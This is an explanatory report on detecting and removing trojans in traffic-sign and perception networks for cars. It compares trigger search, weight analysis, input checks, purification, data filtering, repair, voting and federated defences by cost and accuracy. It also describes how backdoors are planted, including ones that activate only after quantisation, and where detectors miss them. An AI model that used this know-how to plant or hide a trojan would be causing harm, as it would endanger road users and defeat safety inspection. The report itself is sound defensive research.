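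The object-detection rounds also show how quickly the computation can grow. An object detector proposes many boxes in each picture and assigns a class to each, so the inspector has to consider which object carries the trigger, which class the attacker wants and which boxes should change. In the first of these rounds, detection software had 10 minutes per model. Existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse and ABS needed about 50 hours on average, 300 times the limit. The hidden test set contained 144 models, so one graphics card would need 24 hours to check them all at the time limit and 300 days at 50 hours each.

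A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts met the limit with ODSCAN. It selects a few pairs of classes that seem likely to be involved in an attack, searches for a few steps, and then continues only with the boxes that respond most strongly. A scan takes a few hundred seconds. In the developers' own tests on 594 models, ODSCAN's average detection accuracy was 0.94, compared with 0.61 for methods adapted from image classification. It also came first in NIST's second object-detection round, with an AUC of 0.93. So an inspector can avoid much of the search without losing accuracy, at least when the triggers are patches, as they were in most of these models.

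False alarms remained a problem throughout the programme. A model that is bad at telling two classes apart can look trojaned, because a small change to an input can switch the model's answer from one class to the other even without a trojan. The Purdue team built Ex-Ray, which compares each trigger found with the natural differences between the two classes. The team reports that this raised the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%. However, Ex-Ray runs another optimisation for the classes in question, so the better accuracy requires more computation.

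### Why not just look at the weights?

Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a trojan in the model's weights, so it avoids the search and doesn't need to run the model on any image.

A simple version comes from a University of California San Diego team in TrojAI. The last layer of a typical classifier has one row of weights for each class, and the class's score is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight in that row. A trigger that works on every input has to push very different pictures into the target class, and the model often learns to do this with unusually large positive weights in that class's row. The inspector adds up each row and tests whether one total is an outlier. If the sign classifier has 512 features in its last layer, this takes about 22,000 additions, which even a microcontroller could do in well under a second. The test may miss a trigger that doesn't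 work on all inputs, such as a sticker that affects only stop signs.

More elaborate versions train a second model, the detector, to tell clean models from trojaned ones by their weights. Checking a new model then takes a single pass through the detector. Most of the computation goes into training the example models it learns from. One experiment that Reese and colleagues describe used 250 classifiers trained on GTSRB, half of them trojaned. If each took half an hour to train, the full set would take 125 hours. A carmaker that changed the network's design might have to train a new set.

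Preparing the weights made a large difference to the results on those GTSRB classifiers. The classifiers started from different random weights, so equivalent neurons ended up in different places, and comparing the weights directly gave an AUC of 0.44, no better than guessing. Sorting the weights by size first raised the AUC to 0.90. But sorting made the results worse on another set of models, which researchers had adapted from existing ones. For one type of network in that set, the AUC fell from 1.0 to 0.80.

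Weight analysis also becomes less reliable on large models. A network with far more capacity than its task needs can hold a trojan in small changes spread across many weights, and ordinary variation hides them. Differences between models may be another cause of failure. One weight-based detector scored 0.96 in the first object-detection round but only 0.52 in the second, which used more varied datasets and network designs. The best trigger search scored 0.93 in the second round.

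Quantisation and pruning (removing weights that contribute little) change the distribution of a model's weights. Reese and colleagues warn that these changes can look like a trojan or hide one. A detector trained on full-precision models might therefore fail on the compressed version that a car runs.

There is a trade-off between speed and reliability, and one TrojAI team suggests combining weight analysis with trigger search. Weight analysis would screen a large number of models, and trigger search would examine only the suspicious ones. This saves computation, but if weight analysis misses a trojan, trigger search is never run on that model.

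### Testing one image by running the model many times

An input check only has to decide whether the current camera image contains a trigger, without reconstructing the trigger. But a trojaned model gives the same output for a real 80 km/h sign as for a stop sign with a trigger sticker on it, so a single output reveals almost nothing. The check therefore has to measure how altering the image changes the output.

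STRIP, published in 2019, blends the image with pictures from a clean reference set. Take an ordinary stop sign and blend it with 100 other signs. The model's answers become uncertain and vary from one copy to the next. If the stop sign carries a trigger that survives blending, the model keeps answering "80 km/h" with high confidence. STRIP measures this with entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For one copy with scores p₁ to p₄₃ that add up to 1,

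H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

If the model gives 80 km/h a score of 97% and splits the rest evenly among the other 42 classes, the entropy is 0.36 bits, compared with 2 bits if it gives four classes 25% each. STRIP averages the entropy over all copies and flags the image if the average is too low. The developer sets the threshold on clean images so that only a chosen share of them cause false alarms.

STRIP needs one forward pass per copy and no backward pass. At 0.5 ms each, 100 copies take 50 ms, almost four times the 13.3 ms left over per frame in the earlier example. Ten copies would fit, but an average over ten is less reliable than one over 100. STRIP may also fail on the running example with any number of copies, because the trojan activates only when a stop sign and a sticker appear together, and blending can make the stop sign unrecognisable.

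SCALE-UP needs fewer copies and no reference images during the check. It makes each copy by multiplying all pixel values by a different factor and capping them at the maximum. As the factor increases, the image gets brighter until much of it is white. The model's prediction usually changes as a clean image gets brighter, but tends to stay the same for an image with a trigger. The score is the share of copies that keep the original label. With five factors, the check takes 2.5 ms for a cropped sign and 100 ms for the whole perception system.

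Using only five copies allows just six possible scores, so the developer can't tune the false alarm rate finely. A sign in glaring sunlight may already be almost white, so multiplying its pixel values changes little and the label stays the same even without a trigger. Developers would have to test for this on road images before relying on the method.

SentiNet uses gradients to compute a heat map of the pixels that contributed most to an image's predicted class, then cuts out the hottest region and pastes it onto clean reference images. If the model then assigns most of them to that same class, the region behaves like a trigger. SentiNet also pastes a meaningless pattern of the same shape onto the images, to check whether covering part of the picture is enough to confuse the model. With 100 reference images, this requires 200 forward passes and at least one backward pass, which take about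 100 ms for one cropped sign.

With the heat map, SentiNet has to test only one or a few regions of the image. But the method works only if the trigger sits in one place, because a faint pattern spread over the whole image has no single region to cut out.

Detecting the trigger doesn't give the car the correct answer. *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) points out that STRIP and SentiNet are designed to discard suspicious inputs, which a car can't do with a road sign. If the check flags the stickered stop sign, the planner receives a warning that "80 km/h" may be wrong, but no instruction to stop.

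Another TrojAI team tried to do more of the work in advance. Its method, PSMA, uses a network that compares an incoming image's internal features with those of 300 reference images and corrects the incoming image's features if necessary. The team trained the network on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them trojaned. Reese and colleagues report a high "fidelity" score, but give it as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another. Fidelity is the proportional drop in attack success rate multiplied by the share of clean accuracy that remains, so it doesn't measure recovered accuracy. To use PSMA, a carmaker would first need a similar collection of trojaned classifiers.

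### Rebuilding the picture

Input purification changes the image before the model classifies it. Simple changes need little computation. ShrinkPad, which shrinks the image and fills the border, took 3 to 5 ms in tests by Ahlers and colleagues. Purification needs a lot of computation when it tries to restore what the sign looked like without the trigger.

Februus, from 2020, uses a heat map, as SentiNet does, to find the one region that decided the classifier's answer. It removes that region and fills the gap with a generative network trained beforehand on similar images. The classifier then runs again on the repaired image. Each image therefore requires two runs of the classifier, a backward pass to compute the heat map, and a run of the generative network. That is far fewer passes than SentiNet needs, though the generative network may be much larger than the sign classifier. If the heat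 map picks out the word "STOP" instead of the sticker, Februus could erase the evidence the classifier needs to recognise the sign.

Some defences purify an image with a diffusion model, which is a network trained to remove noise from images a little at a time. The defence damages the image enough to break the trigger, and the diffusion model then rebuilds the whole image over many steps. ZIP and SampDetox both do this without needing the trigger's location. ZIP damages the image with blur or a similar transformation, and SampDetox adds noise.

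Each step starts from the result of the one before and is a full pass through a large network. If a purifier took 100 steps and had to finish in 13.3 ms, each step could take at most 0.13 ms. Measured times are much longer. Ahlers and colleagues timed ZIP as a competitor to their own, lighter method, and Miah and Bi (2026) did the same with ZIP and SampDetox in *Lite-BD*.

| Method | Timed by | Average time per image | Hardware |
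|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP | Ahlers and colleagues | 1.40 to 1.53 s, depending on attack and classifier | One Nvidia A100 |
| ZIP | Miah and Bi | 1.35 to 1.74 s, depending on dataset | Not stated |
| SampDetox | Miah and Bi | 5.91 to 7.13 s, depending on dataset | Not stated |

A car at 100 km/h travels 39 metres in 1.4 seconds and 164 metres in 5.91 seconds, so it could pass signs before SampDetox finished. These times are also for small images. Neither paper states the exact size, but both used CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels. A high-definition camera frame has about 2,000 times as many pixels. Purifying only the cropped sign would avoid most of that increase, but a car's chip would still be slower than the A100, which is a data-centre card.

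A careful engineer could probably make both methods faster, since competitors have little reason to optimise a rival's code. But two independent groups obtained similar times for ZIP, which would have to run about 100 times faster on an A100 to fit into 13.3 ms.

Some images may also take much longer than the averages suggest. In Miah and Bi's GTSRB tests, SampDetox took about 4 seconds per image for one attack and 15 seconds for another. It isn't clear why the type of trigger should matter so much, and other programs running on the same machine could explain part of the difference. Neither paper establishes a worst-case latency.

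Long computation doesn't guarantee a good result. With a small patch as the trigger, Ahlers and colleagues found that ZIP's recovered accuracy on GTSRB was only 6%. Miah and Bi, using a different classifier, measured 60% for ZIP and 81% for SampDetox. On CIFAR-10, they measured just 2% and 3%. They attribute this to the 6-by-6-pixel patch being large enough for the diffusion models to reconstruct along with the rest of the picture.

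ZIP and SampDetox both did better against several triggers that faintly change the whole image. On GTSRB, recovered accuracy averaged 70% with ZIP and 78% with SampDetox across ten attacks, but SampDetox also lowered average clean accuracy from 93.3% to 87.5%. In a car, that would mean about six more misread signs in every hundred, even without an attack. The easiest trigger to put on a real sign is a sticker, which is a kind of patch, and the results against patches are too inconsistent to justify taking seconds to process each image.

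### Can a data centre or parallel processing absorb the cost?

If a carmaker runs the trigger search on a server before installation, it only has to pay for the computing time and wait for the result. At an assumed rental price of 2 dollars an hour for a graphics card, a 50-hour scan costs 100 dollars, and the 34-minute search in the running example costs just over a dollar. The searches for different classes are independent, so 43 cards running in parallel could finish the 34-minute search in 48 seconds.

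This works well for one model with a manageable number of classes, but less well as the number of searches grows. A carmaker may need to inspect every update, every compressed version and every subnetwork that could contain its own trojan. Searching all 1,806 class pairs in the perception system would take one card 40 days and cost about 1,900 dollars per version. The carmaker could afford that, but it might not want to delay an urgent safety update until the search finishes. Using more cards would shorten the search but wouldn't lower its cost.

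Input checks can't move to an earlier stage in the same way, because there is no suspicious image to check until the car encounters the sign. But they can process their copies of the image in parallel. Suppose the sign classifier needs 1.1 billion operations per image, roughly as many as ResNet-18, a common small network, needs for a 32-by-32-pixel image. One hundred STRIP copies then need 110 billion operations. At the 14.7 trillion operations per second measured on the Jetson AGX Orin, a batch of 100 would take about 7.5 ms instead of the 50 ms for separate passes. One sign would fit into the spare 13.3 ms, but two would need 15 ms and miss the deadline.

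That calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the chip runs at its full measured speed and that the driving software uses none of its capacity. Batching also saves time without reducing the number of operations, so the computer still has to get rid of the heat from all 110 billion.

Diffusion models gain much less from parallel processing. A chip can purify several images at once, but the steps for each image must run one after another. The car could reserve purification for images that a faster check has flagged, as Ahlers and colleagues assume when they compare ZIP with their own method. If the check flags one image in a thousand, ZIP's average time falls to 1.4 ms per image. Each flagged image still takes 1.4 seconds, even if it shows a stop sign that the car is approaching.

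## Which defences can be built into training?

A carmaker can avoid adding computation in the car by applying a defence during training or repairing the model straight afterwards. The time a car needs to classify an image depends mainly on the size of the network, and most of these defences change only the values of the weights. Filtering the data, unlearning poisoned examples and fine-tuning all leave the installed model as fast as before. Certified voting slows classification because the car has to run many models instead of one. These defences use extra server time and often reduce accuracy on clean images, and most work only if the carmaker controls the training.

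### Filtering poisoned images out of the data

In the running example, a poisoned training image shows a stop sign with a yellow sticker and carries the label "80 km/h". Anyone who saw the image would notice the false label, but few developers look at all 39,209 training images in GTSRB, and a fleet collects far more. Data filtering finds such images by examining the model's internal features. A trojaned model recognises a real 80 km/h sign by its digits and the poisoned image by the combination of stop sign and sticker, so their features differ even though the model gives both the same label.

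Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, turned this difference into a procedure:

1. Train a model on the suspect data as usual.
2. Run every training image through it once and record the features in the last hidden layer.
3. Take one class at a time, compress each image's features to ten numbers, and split the images into two clusters.
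4. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The third step always produces two clusters, even in a clean class. The quickest test is to compare their sizes, and a small cluster may be the poisoned one. But some clean classes split 70 to 30, as would a class with 30% poisoned images. Chen and colleagues had the best results with a slower test, in which they trained a new model without the suspicious cluster and then used it to classify the images in that cluster. If the new model classifies most of the images labelled as 80 km/h signs as stop signs, those labels are probably false.

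One of their experiments closely matches the running example. They put a picture of a sticky note on stop signs from LISA, a US dataset, and labelled them as speed limits. Clustering separated the poisoned images from the clean ones without error when they poisoned 15% or 33% of a class. The attack affected only stop signs, and Neural Cleanse can miss that kind of trojan. But the researchers couldn't get the trojan to work when they poisoned 10% or less, so the experiment doesn't show how well clustering finds rarer poison on road signs.

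Other results are less encouraging. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* reports that feature clustering separates poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested activation clustering on triggers found in models trained without an attack. The measured separation between the two clusters was often as high for clean sets of images as for sets that included triggers.

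Spectral signatures use the same features but give each image a score instead of forming clusters. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, compute it separately for each class:

score of image i = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)²

Here hᵢ is the image's features, h̄ is the average features of its class, and v is the direction in which the features of that class vary most. A group of poisoned images whose features are far from the others increases the variation in its direction, so v points roughly towards the group and its images get high scores.

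Suppose a class has eight clean images and two poisoned ones, with only two features per image. The average is (2, 0).

| Images | Features | Difference from average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four clean | (0, 1) | (−2, 1) | 4 |
| Four clean | (0, −1) | (−2, −1) | 4 |
| Two poisoned | (10, 0) | (8, 0) | 64 |

The first feature varies much more than the second, so v is (1, 0) and the score is the square of the difference in the first feature. The developer must assume an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the filter removes 1.5 times that number. With a limit of two, it removes three images, both poisoned ones and one clean one. The developer then trains a new model on the remaining images.

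Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the score separates the two groups. If σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction and ε is the poisoned share of the class, it is enough that

(distance between the group averages)² ≥ 6σ² ÷ ε.

With 5% poisoned images, the averages have to be about 11 standard deviations apart, and with 1%, about 24. The researchers did not try to find the smallest possible constant, so the filter may work at shorter distances. The formula still shows why rare poison is harder to find, since a few images barely increase the spread of the class.

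In experiments on CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images in a class of 5,000 gave the attack a success rate of about 90%. Filtering and retraining brought the rate to within one percentage point of that for a network trained on clean data. Some of the triggers were single pixels, so the spectral score may find poison that clustering misses.

Filtering needs little computation apart from the second training run. At 0.5 ms per image, recording the features of all GTSRB training images takes 20 seconds. Losing clean data can be a bigger problem. The developer doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so the filter removes images from every class. With an assumed limit of 100 poisoned images, it would remove 150 from each of the 43 classes, or 6,450 in total, which is 16% of the data. Rare signs would lose the largest share of their images.

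Both filters also rely on poisoned images differing from the rest of their class. In clean-label poisoning, an altered image of an 80 km/h sign keeps its true label and shares most of its features with other images of 80 km/h signs, so the filters may miss it.

### Unlearning what the model learns too fast

Anti-backdoor learning needs no second training run. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks and tracked the loss on clean and poisoned images separately. In six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was close to zero after two epochs (passes through the training data). A rule such as "a sticker means 80 km/h" is much simpler than the rules for telling 43 kinds of sign apart, so the network learns it sooner.

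Simply deleting the images with the lowest loss doesn't work well. Some poisoned images keep a high loss, and certain attacks succeed with as few as 50 examples. If the developer waits too long, many clean images have a low loss as well. Li and colleagues therefore widen the gap with a modified loss in the early part of training:

minimise the average of sign(L − 0.5) · L over all images.

While an image's loss L is above 0.5, this is ordinary training. Below 0.5 the sign changes, and training pushes the loss back up. A loss of 0.5 means that the model gives the label a score of about 61%, so clean images tend to stay near that level. The loss on poisoned images falls so fast that many of them end up far below it. The developer then isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss and continues with

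minimise (average L over the remaining images) − (average L over the isolated images).

The minus sign makes the model unlearn the link between the trigger and the target class. In GTSRB, the isolated 1% is 392 images. If the attacker poisoned 10% of the data, more than 3,500 poisoned images would remain in the other group and continue to teach the model the trojan. Unlearning can still succeed because each term is an average over its group, so the 392 isolated images count as much in total as the other 38,817. Li and colleagues report that isolating 1% was enough even when half the data was poisoned. They also report that, across ten attacks, clean accuracy was almost the same as after training on clean data, and attack success rates were close to random guessing.

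The method is less reliable when poison is rare. On CIFAR-10, four of six attacks reached a success rate of nearly 100% with 0.5% of the data poisoned. In GTSRB, 0.5% would be 196 images, so at least half of the 392 isolated images would be clean, and the model would unlearn correct labels. An adaptive attacker could also choose a trigger that the network learns more slowly. Two of the nine attacks already slowed learning to some extent.

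### Training on altered images

Hapuarachchi and colleagues also developed a defence against their attack, described earlier, which adds faint patterns to the training images. The defence disrupts the patterns with nonlinear transformations: converting the images to greyscale, changing their brightness and hue, or inverting their colours. It applies one transformation to the whole training set, trains the network for 20 epochs and measures accuracy on clean validation images. If accuracy is too low, it adds a copy of the training set altered by another transformation and trains again.

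With all three transformations, accuracy on GTSRB recovered from 10.6% to 96.05%. Against the two weaker versions of the attack, greyscale alone brought accuracy to 99.59% and 99.86%. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, reached only 91.52% against the strongest version. The installed network stays the same size, but the training set grows with each round. Three rounds need about six times the computation of a single run, because they process one, two and then three copies of the data.

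A carmaker may be able to stop this attack more easily by adding clean images to the training data, since the attack fails when about 5% of that data is clean. The defence uses 7,842 clean validation images, and adding about 1,650 of them to the 31,367 poisoned ones would reach that share. The experiment also provides little evidence about trojans, because the attack had no trigger. Converting images to greyscale would change the colour of a yellow sticker but not its shape, so the network could still learn to respond to the sticker.

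The paper also describes a small network trained to recognise poisoned images, which was right more than 99% of the time. But it was trained on labelled examples of the same attack, which a carmaker wouldn't normally have.

### Repairing a finished model

Repair suits a carmaker that bought a model and never saw its training data, because it needs only the weights and a clean reference set. Fine-tuning continues training on the clean images to try to remove the trojan. Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, because a trojan may use neurons that respond only to the trigger, like those in the *BadNets* detector. Fine-pruning combines the two methods.

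None of these is reliable. Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, tested them on CIFAR-10 against seven attacks that succeeded 96.91% of the time on average. Fine-tuning reduced the average to 38.86% and fine-pruning to 52.31%, with no loss of average clean accuracy. Results varied widely between triggers. Fine-tuning left a success rate of only 1.48% for the patch used in *BadNets*, but 96.11% for a trigger blended faintly into the whole image.

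Their explanation is that a trojaned model already classifies clean images well. The loss on the reference set is low from the start, so fine-tuning hardly changes the weights. When the researchers moved the weights further in the same direction than fine-tuning had taken them, attack success fell sharply and clean accuracy hardly changed. Their own method, D3, therefore looks for weights that

maximise the distance from the original weights, while keeping the average loss on clean images at or below 0.1.

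D3 measures the distance only in selected layers, to avoid overfitting the small reference set. It also holds the overall size of the weights in those layers fixed, because otherwise it could increase the distance just by multiplying them all by the same number. D3 reduced the success rate of the blended trigger to 0.22%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.47% to 92.29%.

The researchers also tried an adaptive attack, which trains the trojan to survive changes to the weights. At the attack's strongest setting, the patch trigger still worked on 71% of images after fine-tuning but on only 1.2% after D3. That is a good sign, though the same people designed both the defence and the attack. The TrojAI researchers considered complete removal of trojans an unsolved problem.

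#### What MergeGuard's speedup means

Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Jandali and Koushanfar (2025), in *MergeGuard*, describe a repair that also makes some models smaller. A network normally has a nonlinear function between two layers. MergeGuard uses one that leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative numbers by α. During fine-tuning it adds (1 − α)² to the loss, which pushes α towards 1. At α = 1 the function changes nothing, and the two layers reduce to one:

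W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂).

The researchers expect this to disrupt the trojan because it forces large changes in the final layers, where they assume the trojan sits.

They report that their repair ran 17.7 times as fast as Neural Cleanse, 10.6 times as fast as fine-pruning and 3.0 times as fast as FT-SAM, a modified form of fine-tuning. The tests used one Nvidia A6000 graphics card and a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. The repaired model had 15% fewer parameters and needed 14% fewer operations. If the 20 ms perception model from the earlier example were a transformer of this kind, a forward pass might take about 17 ms after the repair.

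Across five attacks, MergeGuard reduced the average attack success rate on the transformer from 93.52% to 5.21%, while average clean accuracy fell from 94.66% to 93.21%. This average understates the loss of accuracy because one attack had damaged the model so badly that the repair raised its accuracy from 86.82% to 92.94%. For the other four attacks, average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.3%.

Neural Cleanse did better than MergeGuard against the patch trigger, the kind most like a sticker on a sign. It reduced the attack success rate to 0.27% with 96.76% clean accuracy, compared with 11.38% and 93.55% for MergeGuard. But Neural Cleanse largely failed against two of the other attacks. Since repair happens on a server, a carmaker would probably care more about these differences than about the 17.7-fold speedup.

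MergeGuard can also make a convolutional network larger. Merging two layers with 3-by-3 filters produces one layer with 5-by-5 filters. If every layer has the same number of channels, the merge replaces 18 weights with 25 for each pair of input and output channels, an increase of 39%. A carmaker would have to check the size of the repaired model before assuming that merging has made it smaller.

#### How good the clean reference set has to be

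These repairs depend heavily on the reference images. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, repaired the same kind of trojaned CIFAR-10 model with reference sets from different sources, each 5% of the size of the training set. After plain fine-tuning against a patch trigger, the results were:

| Reference images | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
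|---|---|---|
| Held back from the original dataset | 88.72% | 1.90% |
| Altered brightness | 88.23% | 1.57% |
| Synthetic | 86.19% | 3.23% |
| Taken from another dataset | 76.42% | 1.67% |

A repair can therefore remove a trojan and still ruin the model. Changing the brightness did little harm, which is encouraging for a carmaker whose reference images come from different weather or times of day. Images from another country or camera could give results closer to those in the last row.

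The researchers reduced the damage by altering each reference image slightly until the trojaned model classified it with more confidence. With images from another dataset, this raised accuracy from 76.42% to 85.06%. On GTSRB, they used synthetic signs and FT-SAM to repair a model. Accuracy rose from 90.08% to 96.62% for the patch trigger, and the attack success rate stayed below 0.5%.

The size of the reference set matters too. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, tested a related repair on a classifier of network traffic, a task close to intrusion detection in a car. A reference set of 1% of the training data was too small to stop the attack. With 5%, the attack success rate fell from about 65% to 30%, and even 10% didn't stop it completely.

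### Letting many models vote

All the defences so far rest on assumptions about how poisoned images look or how a network learns them. Certified voting instead assumes a limit on the number of poisoned examples. In Deep Partition Aggregation, the developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and classifies each image by a vote of the models. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based on the example's content, so adding or removing one example affects only one part.

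One poisoned example can therefore change only one model and one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the leading class to the runner-up, which reduces the margin by two. If the leading class has a votes and the runner-up has b, then after r insertions or removals the leader has at least a − r votes and the runner-up at most b + r. The leader is certain to win if a − r > b + r, which means

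r < (a − b) ÷ 2.

If 140 of 250 models classify the stop sign with the sticker as "stop" and 60 as "80 km/h", the margin is 80 votes, and the answer would be the same with up to 39 training examples inserted or removed. Changing an existing image can count as one removal and one insertion, so the guarantee covers only 19 changed images. It holds for any trigger, and even an adaptive attacker would have to poison more examples to get around it.

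But the guarantee is small in practice. Severi and colleagues cite a result in which 250 models guaranteed the answer for half of CIFAR-10 against nine insertions or removals. Tran and colleagues attacked the same dataset with 250 poisoned images. Adding models would leave less data for each, and splitting GTSRB into 250 parts already leaves only 157 images per model, fewer than four per class, so each model will misread more signs.

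Training the 250 models takes about as much computation as training one model on all the data, because each processes only a 250th of it. But the car has to run all 250 on each sign, which takes 125 ms at 0.5 ms per model, and only 13.3 ms is available per frame. Running 250 copies of the whole perception system would take five seconds. Batching can't solve this, because each model has its own weights to read from memory. If each sign classifier has 11 million weights at four bytes each, the full set occupies 11 GB, and just reading it takes about 67 ms at the memory speed measured on the Jetson AGX Orin.

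The car could run 26 sign classifiers in 13.3 ms if it saw only one sign per frame. Even a unanimous vote of 26 would tolerate only 12 insertions or removals. A developer could train a single model to imitate the vote, which would restore the speed, but the guarantee would not cover that model.

### Learning from a fleet

In federated learning, each car trains the model on its own recordings, and the central server combines the resulting weights in an average in which cars with more data count for more:

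new weights = Σ nₖwₖ ÷ Σ nₖ,

where wₖ are the weights from car k and nₖ is the number of images it trained on. This doesn't slow the installed model, but each car has to run backward passes, which it can do while parked.

In *SecFedDrive*, Kumar, Ebbrecht and colleagues tested a trojan in a steering model that ten simulated participants trained together. With one attacker among the ten, the trojan succeeded 93.58% of the time without a defence and 1.96% of the time with theirs. With five attackers, the rates were 99.73% and 2.10%. Each participant trained for 137 seconds on one dataset and 244 on the other, while the server needed 398 and 670 seconds. These times come from a simulation, not a car's computer.

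The defence first compares each camera frame with the previous one and discards frames that differ too much. This check alone left attack success rates of 32% to 34%. It might miss a real sticker, which would stay in view from one frame to the next, and an animal running into the road could cause a false alarm. An attacker who controls the car's software could also switch the check off.

The second part is a version of Neural Cleanse that looks for cars whose models can be made to misclassify inputs with an unusually small trigger. It also prunes and retrains suspicious neurons. With five attackers among ten cars, small triggers would no longer be unusual, so pruning and retraining probably provided most of the defence.

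*SecFedDrive* combines the weights with an ordinary average, which a single car can distort badly. Suppose ten cars with equal amounts of data each propose a change to one weight. Nine honest cars propose +0.1, and a malicious car proposes −9.9. The average is −0.9, so the weight moves in the opposite direction to the one the nine honest cars proposed.

Robust averaging limits how much any one car can affect the average. If the server caps every proposed change at 0.2 in either direction, the average becomes +0.07. If it discards the highest and lowest proposals before averaging, or takes the median, the result is +0.1. As long as most cars are honest, the median can't leave the range of the honest proposals. An attacker can still stay inside that range and push the weights a little in each round.

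Honest cars can look malicious because they drive in different places. Suppose eight of ten cars drive in southern Spain and two in northern Norway, and a certain weight helps the model read signs partly covered by snow. The Spanish cars propose no change to that weight and the Norwegian cars propose +0.5. The average is +0.1, but the median is zero, so a model updated with the median never learns about snow from these cars. Two attackers training the model to respond to a sticker would produce the same pattern of numbers.

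The server could compare cars only with others in the same region, but an attacker would then need fewer cars to form a majority. It could also test each car's weights on clean reference images, but a trojan wouldn't show up on those. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses the spectral score in federated learning to look for poisoned examples by their features, not just by the car's weights. These checks are harder if the system hides individual contributions to protect drivers' privacy, because the server may then see only their sum.

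### When a supplier controls the training

Most of these defences fail if the supplier is the attacker, because the supplier could skip the defence, or apply it and insert the trojan afterwards. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter the data but not the training process or the finished model, and Tran and colleagues also assume that the user trains the model. Li and colleagues assume that the defender has full control over training.

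| Defence | What the carmaker must have | Usable on a purchased model | Time to classify an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Training data and control of training | No | Unchanged |
| Anti-backdoor learning | Training data and control of training | No | Unchanged |
| Altered training images | The same, plus clean validation images | No | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning, including D3 | Weights and a clean reference set | Yes | Unchanged |
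| Pruning | Weights and a clean reference set | Yes | Unchanged or shorter |
| MergeGuard | Weights and a clean reference set | Yes | Probably shorter for the tested transformer, possibly longer for convolutional networks |
| Certified voting | Training data and control of training | No | Multiplied by the number of models, if run one after another |
| Robust averaging | Control of the central server | No | Unchanged |

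A carmaker could require the supplier to hand over the training data, then filter it and train a new model itself. That would also remove any trojan the supplier put directly into the weights, but the carmaker would be paying for the training twice. If the camera unit is sealed, the carmaker can't even fine-tune the model.

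## Is it enough to check the model before it is installed?

Checking a model before installation is enough only if the check would find the trojan and the car runs exactly the version checked. Developers usually change a model after testing it, such as by compressing it for the car's chip, and researchers have built trojans that appear only after such a change. A carmaker can prevent many of these problems with little extra work by checking the final version and making sure the car accepts only that version.

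### The case for a single inspection

Cars of the same type run copies of the same model, so one inspection covers all of them. The slowest trigger search in the running example cost about 1,900 dollars, or a fifth of a cent per car in a fleet of a million. If a check inside the car needed a chip that cost 5 dollars more, the same fleet would cost 5 million dollars more.

Inspecting the model on a server avoids the car's limits on time and power, and lets an engineer try several methods on the same model. The engineer can spend a day investigating a false alarm, whereas a car has to react to one within a fraction of a second. Inspection can also be accurate, as the best trigger searches in the TrojAI programme showed.

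All of this assumes that the car runs the inspected model. The running model can differ for four reasons: quantisation and compilation change the model's arithmetic, an adaptive network switches between versions of itself, updates replace the weights, and an intruder can alter the weights after installation.

### Trojans that appear after quantisation

Quantisation replaces each weight w with a whole number:

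stored number = round(w ÷ s),

where s is a scale that the software chooses for each layer. If s is 0.01, weights of 0.108 and 0.112 both become 11, and the car computes with 0.11 in either case. Many different full-precision models therefore turn into the same quantised model. An attacker can supply one that behaves well before rounding and contains a trojan afterwards.

Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, demonstrated this with TensorFlow Lite, Google's standard tool for preparing models for small devices. They trained three types of network on GTSRB and other datasets, with a small square as the trigger, and then converted the weights from 32 to 8 bits. These are their results for GTSRB:

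| Network | Clean accuracy, before and after | Attack success rate before | Attack success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 98.65%, 98.85% | 0.41% | 98.79% |
| ResNet18 | 98.67%, 98.68% | 0.25% | 99.84% |
| ResNet50 | 98.65%, 99.11% | 0.27% | 99.52% |

Even a tester who knew the trigger would have found nothing wrong with the full-precision models. Google's team confirmed to the researchers that adjusting TensorFlow Lite wouldn't solve the problem, because the flaw comes from rounding in general.

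Other researchers have found the same effect. In *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 9% to 29% at full precision and 96% to 100% at 4 bits. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications* (2026) reports rates above 90% at 8 bits on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs.

Ma and colleagues give three reasons why people tend not to inspect the quantised model, even though that is the obvious answer. Inspection tools need full-precision numbers and gradients, which a TensorFlow Lite file doesn't provide. Integer models can also run very slowly on desktop computers, and on the researchers' machine one pass through 50,000 images would have taken about 83 hours. Finally, a developer who makes several quantised versions has to inspect each one.

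A carmaker can deal with all three. An engineer can multiply the stored whole numbers by their scales to get a full-precision copy of the rounded model, then search that copy for a trigger. Ma and colleagues cut the 83 hours to about two minutes by imitating the integer arithmetic with ordinary floating-point numbers. Inspecting six versions of the sign classifier at 34 minutes each would take 3.4 hours on one graphics card.

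But inspecting the right version doesn't guarantee finding the trojan. Neural Cleanse flagged only four of the nine quantised models that contained one. The researchers also built a trojan that, like the one in the running example, affects only images of certain classes. It worked on 97.5% of the relevant images after quantisation, and all four detection methods they tried missed it even in the quantised model.

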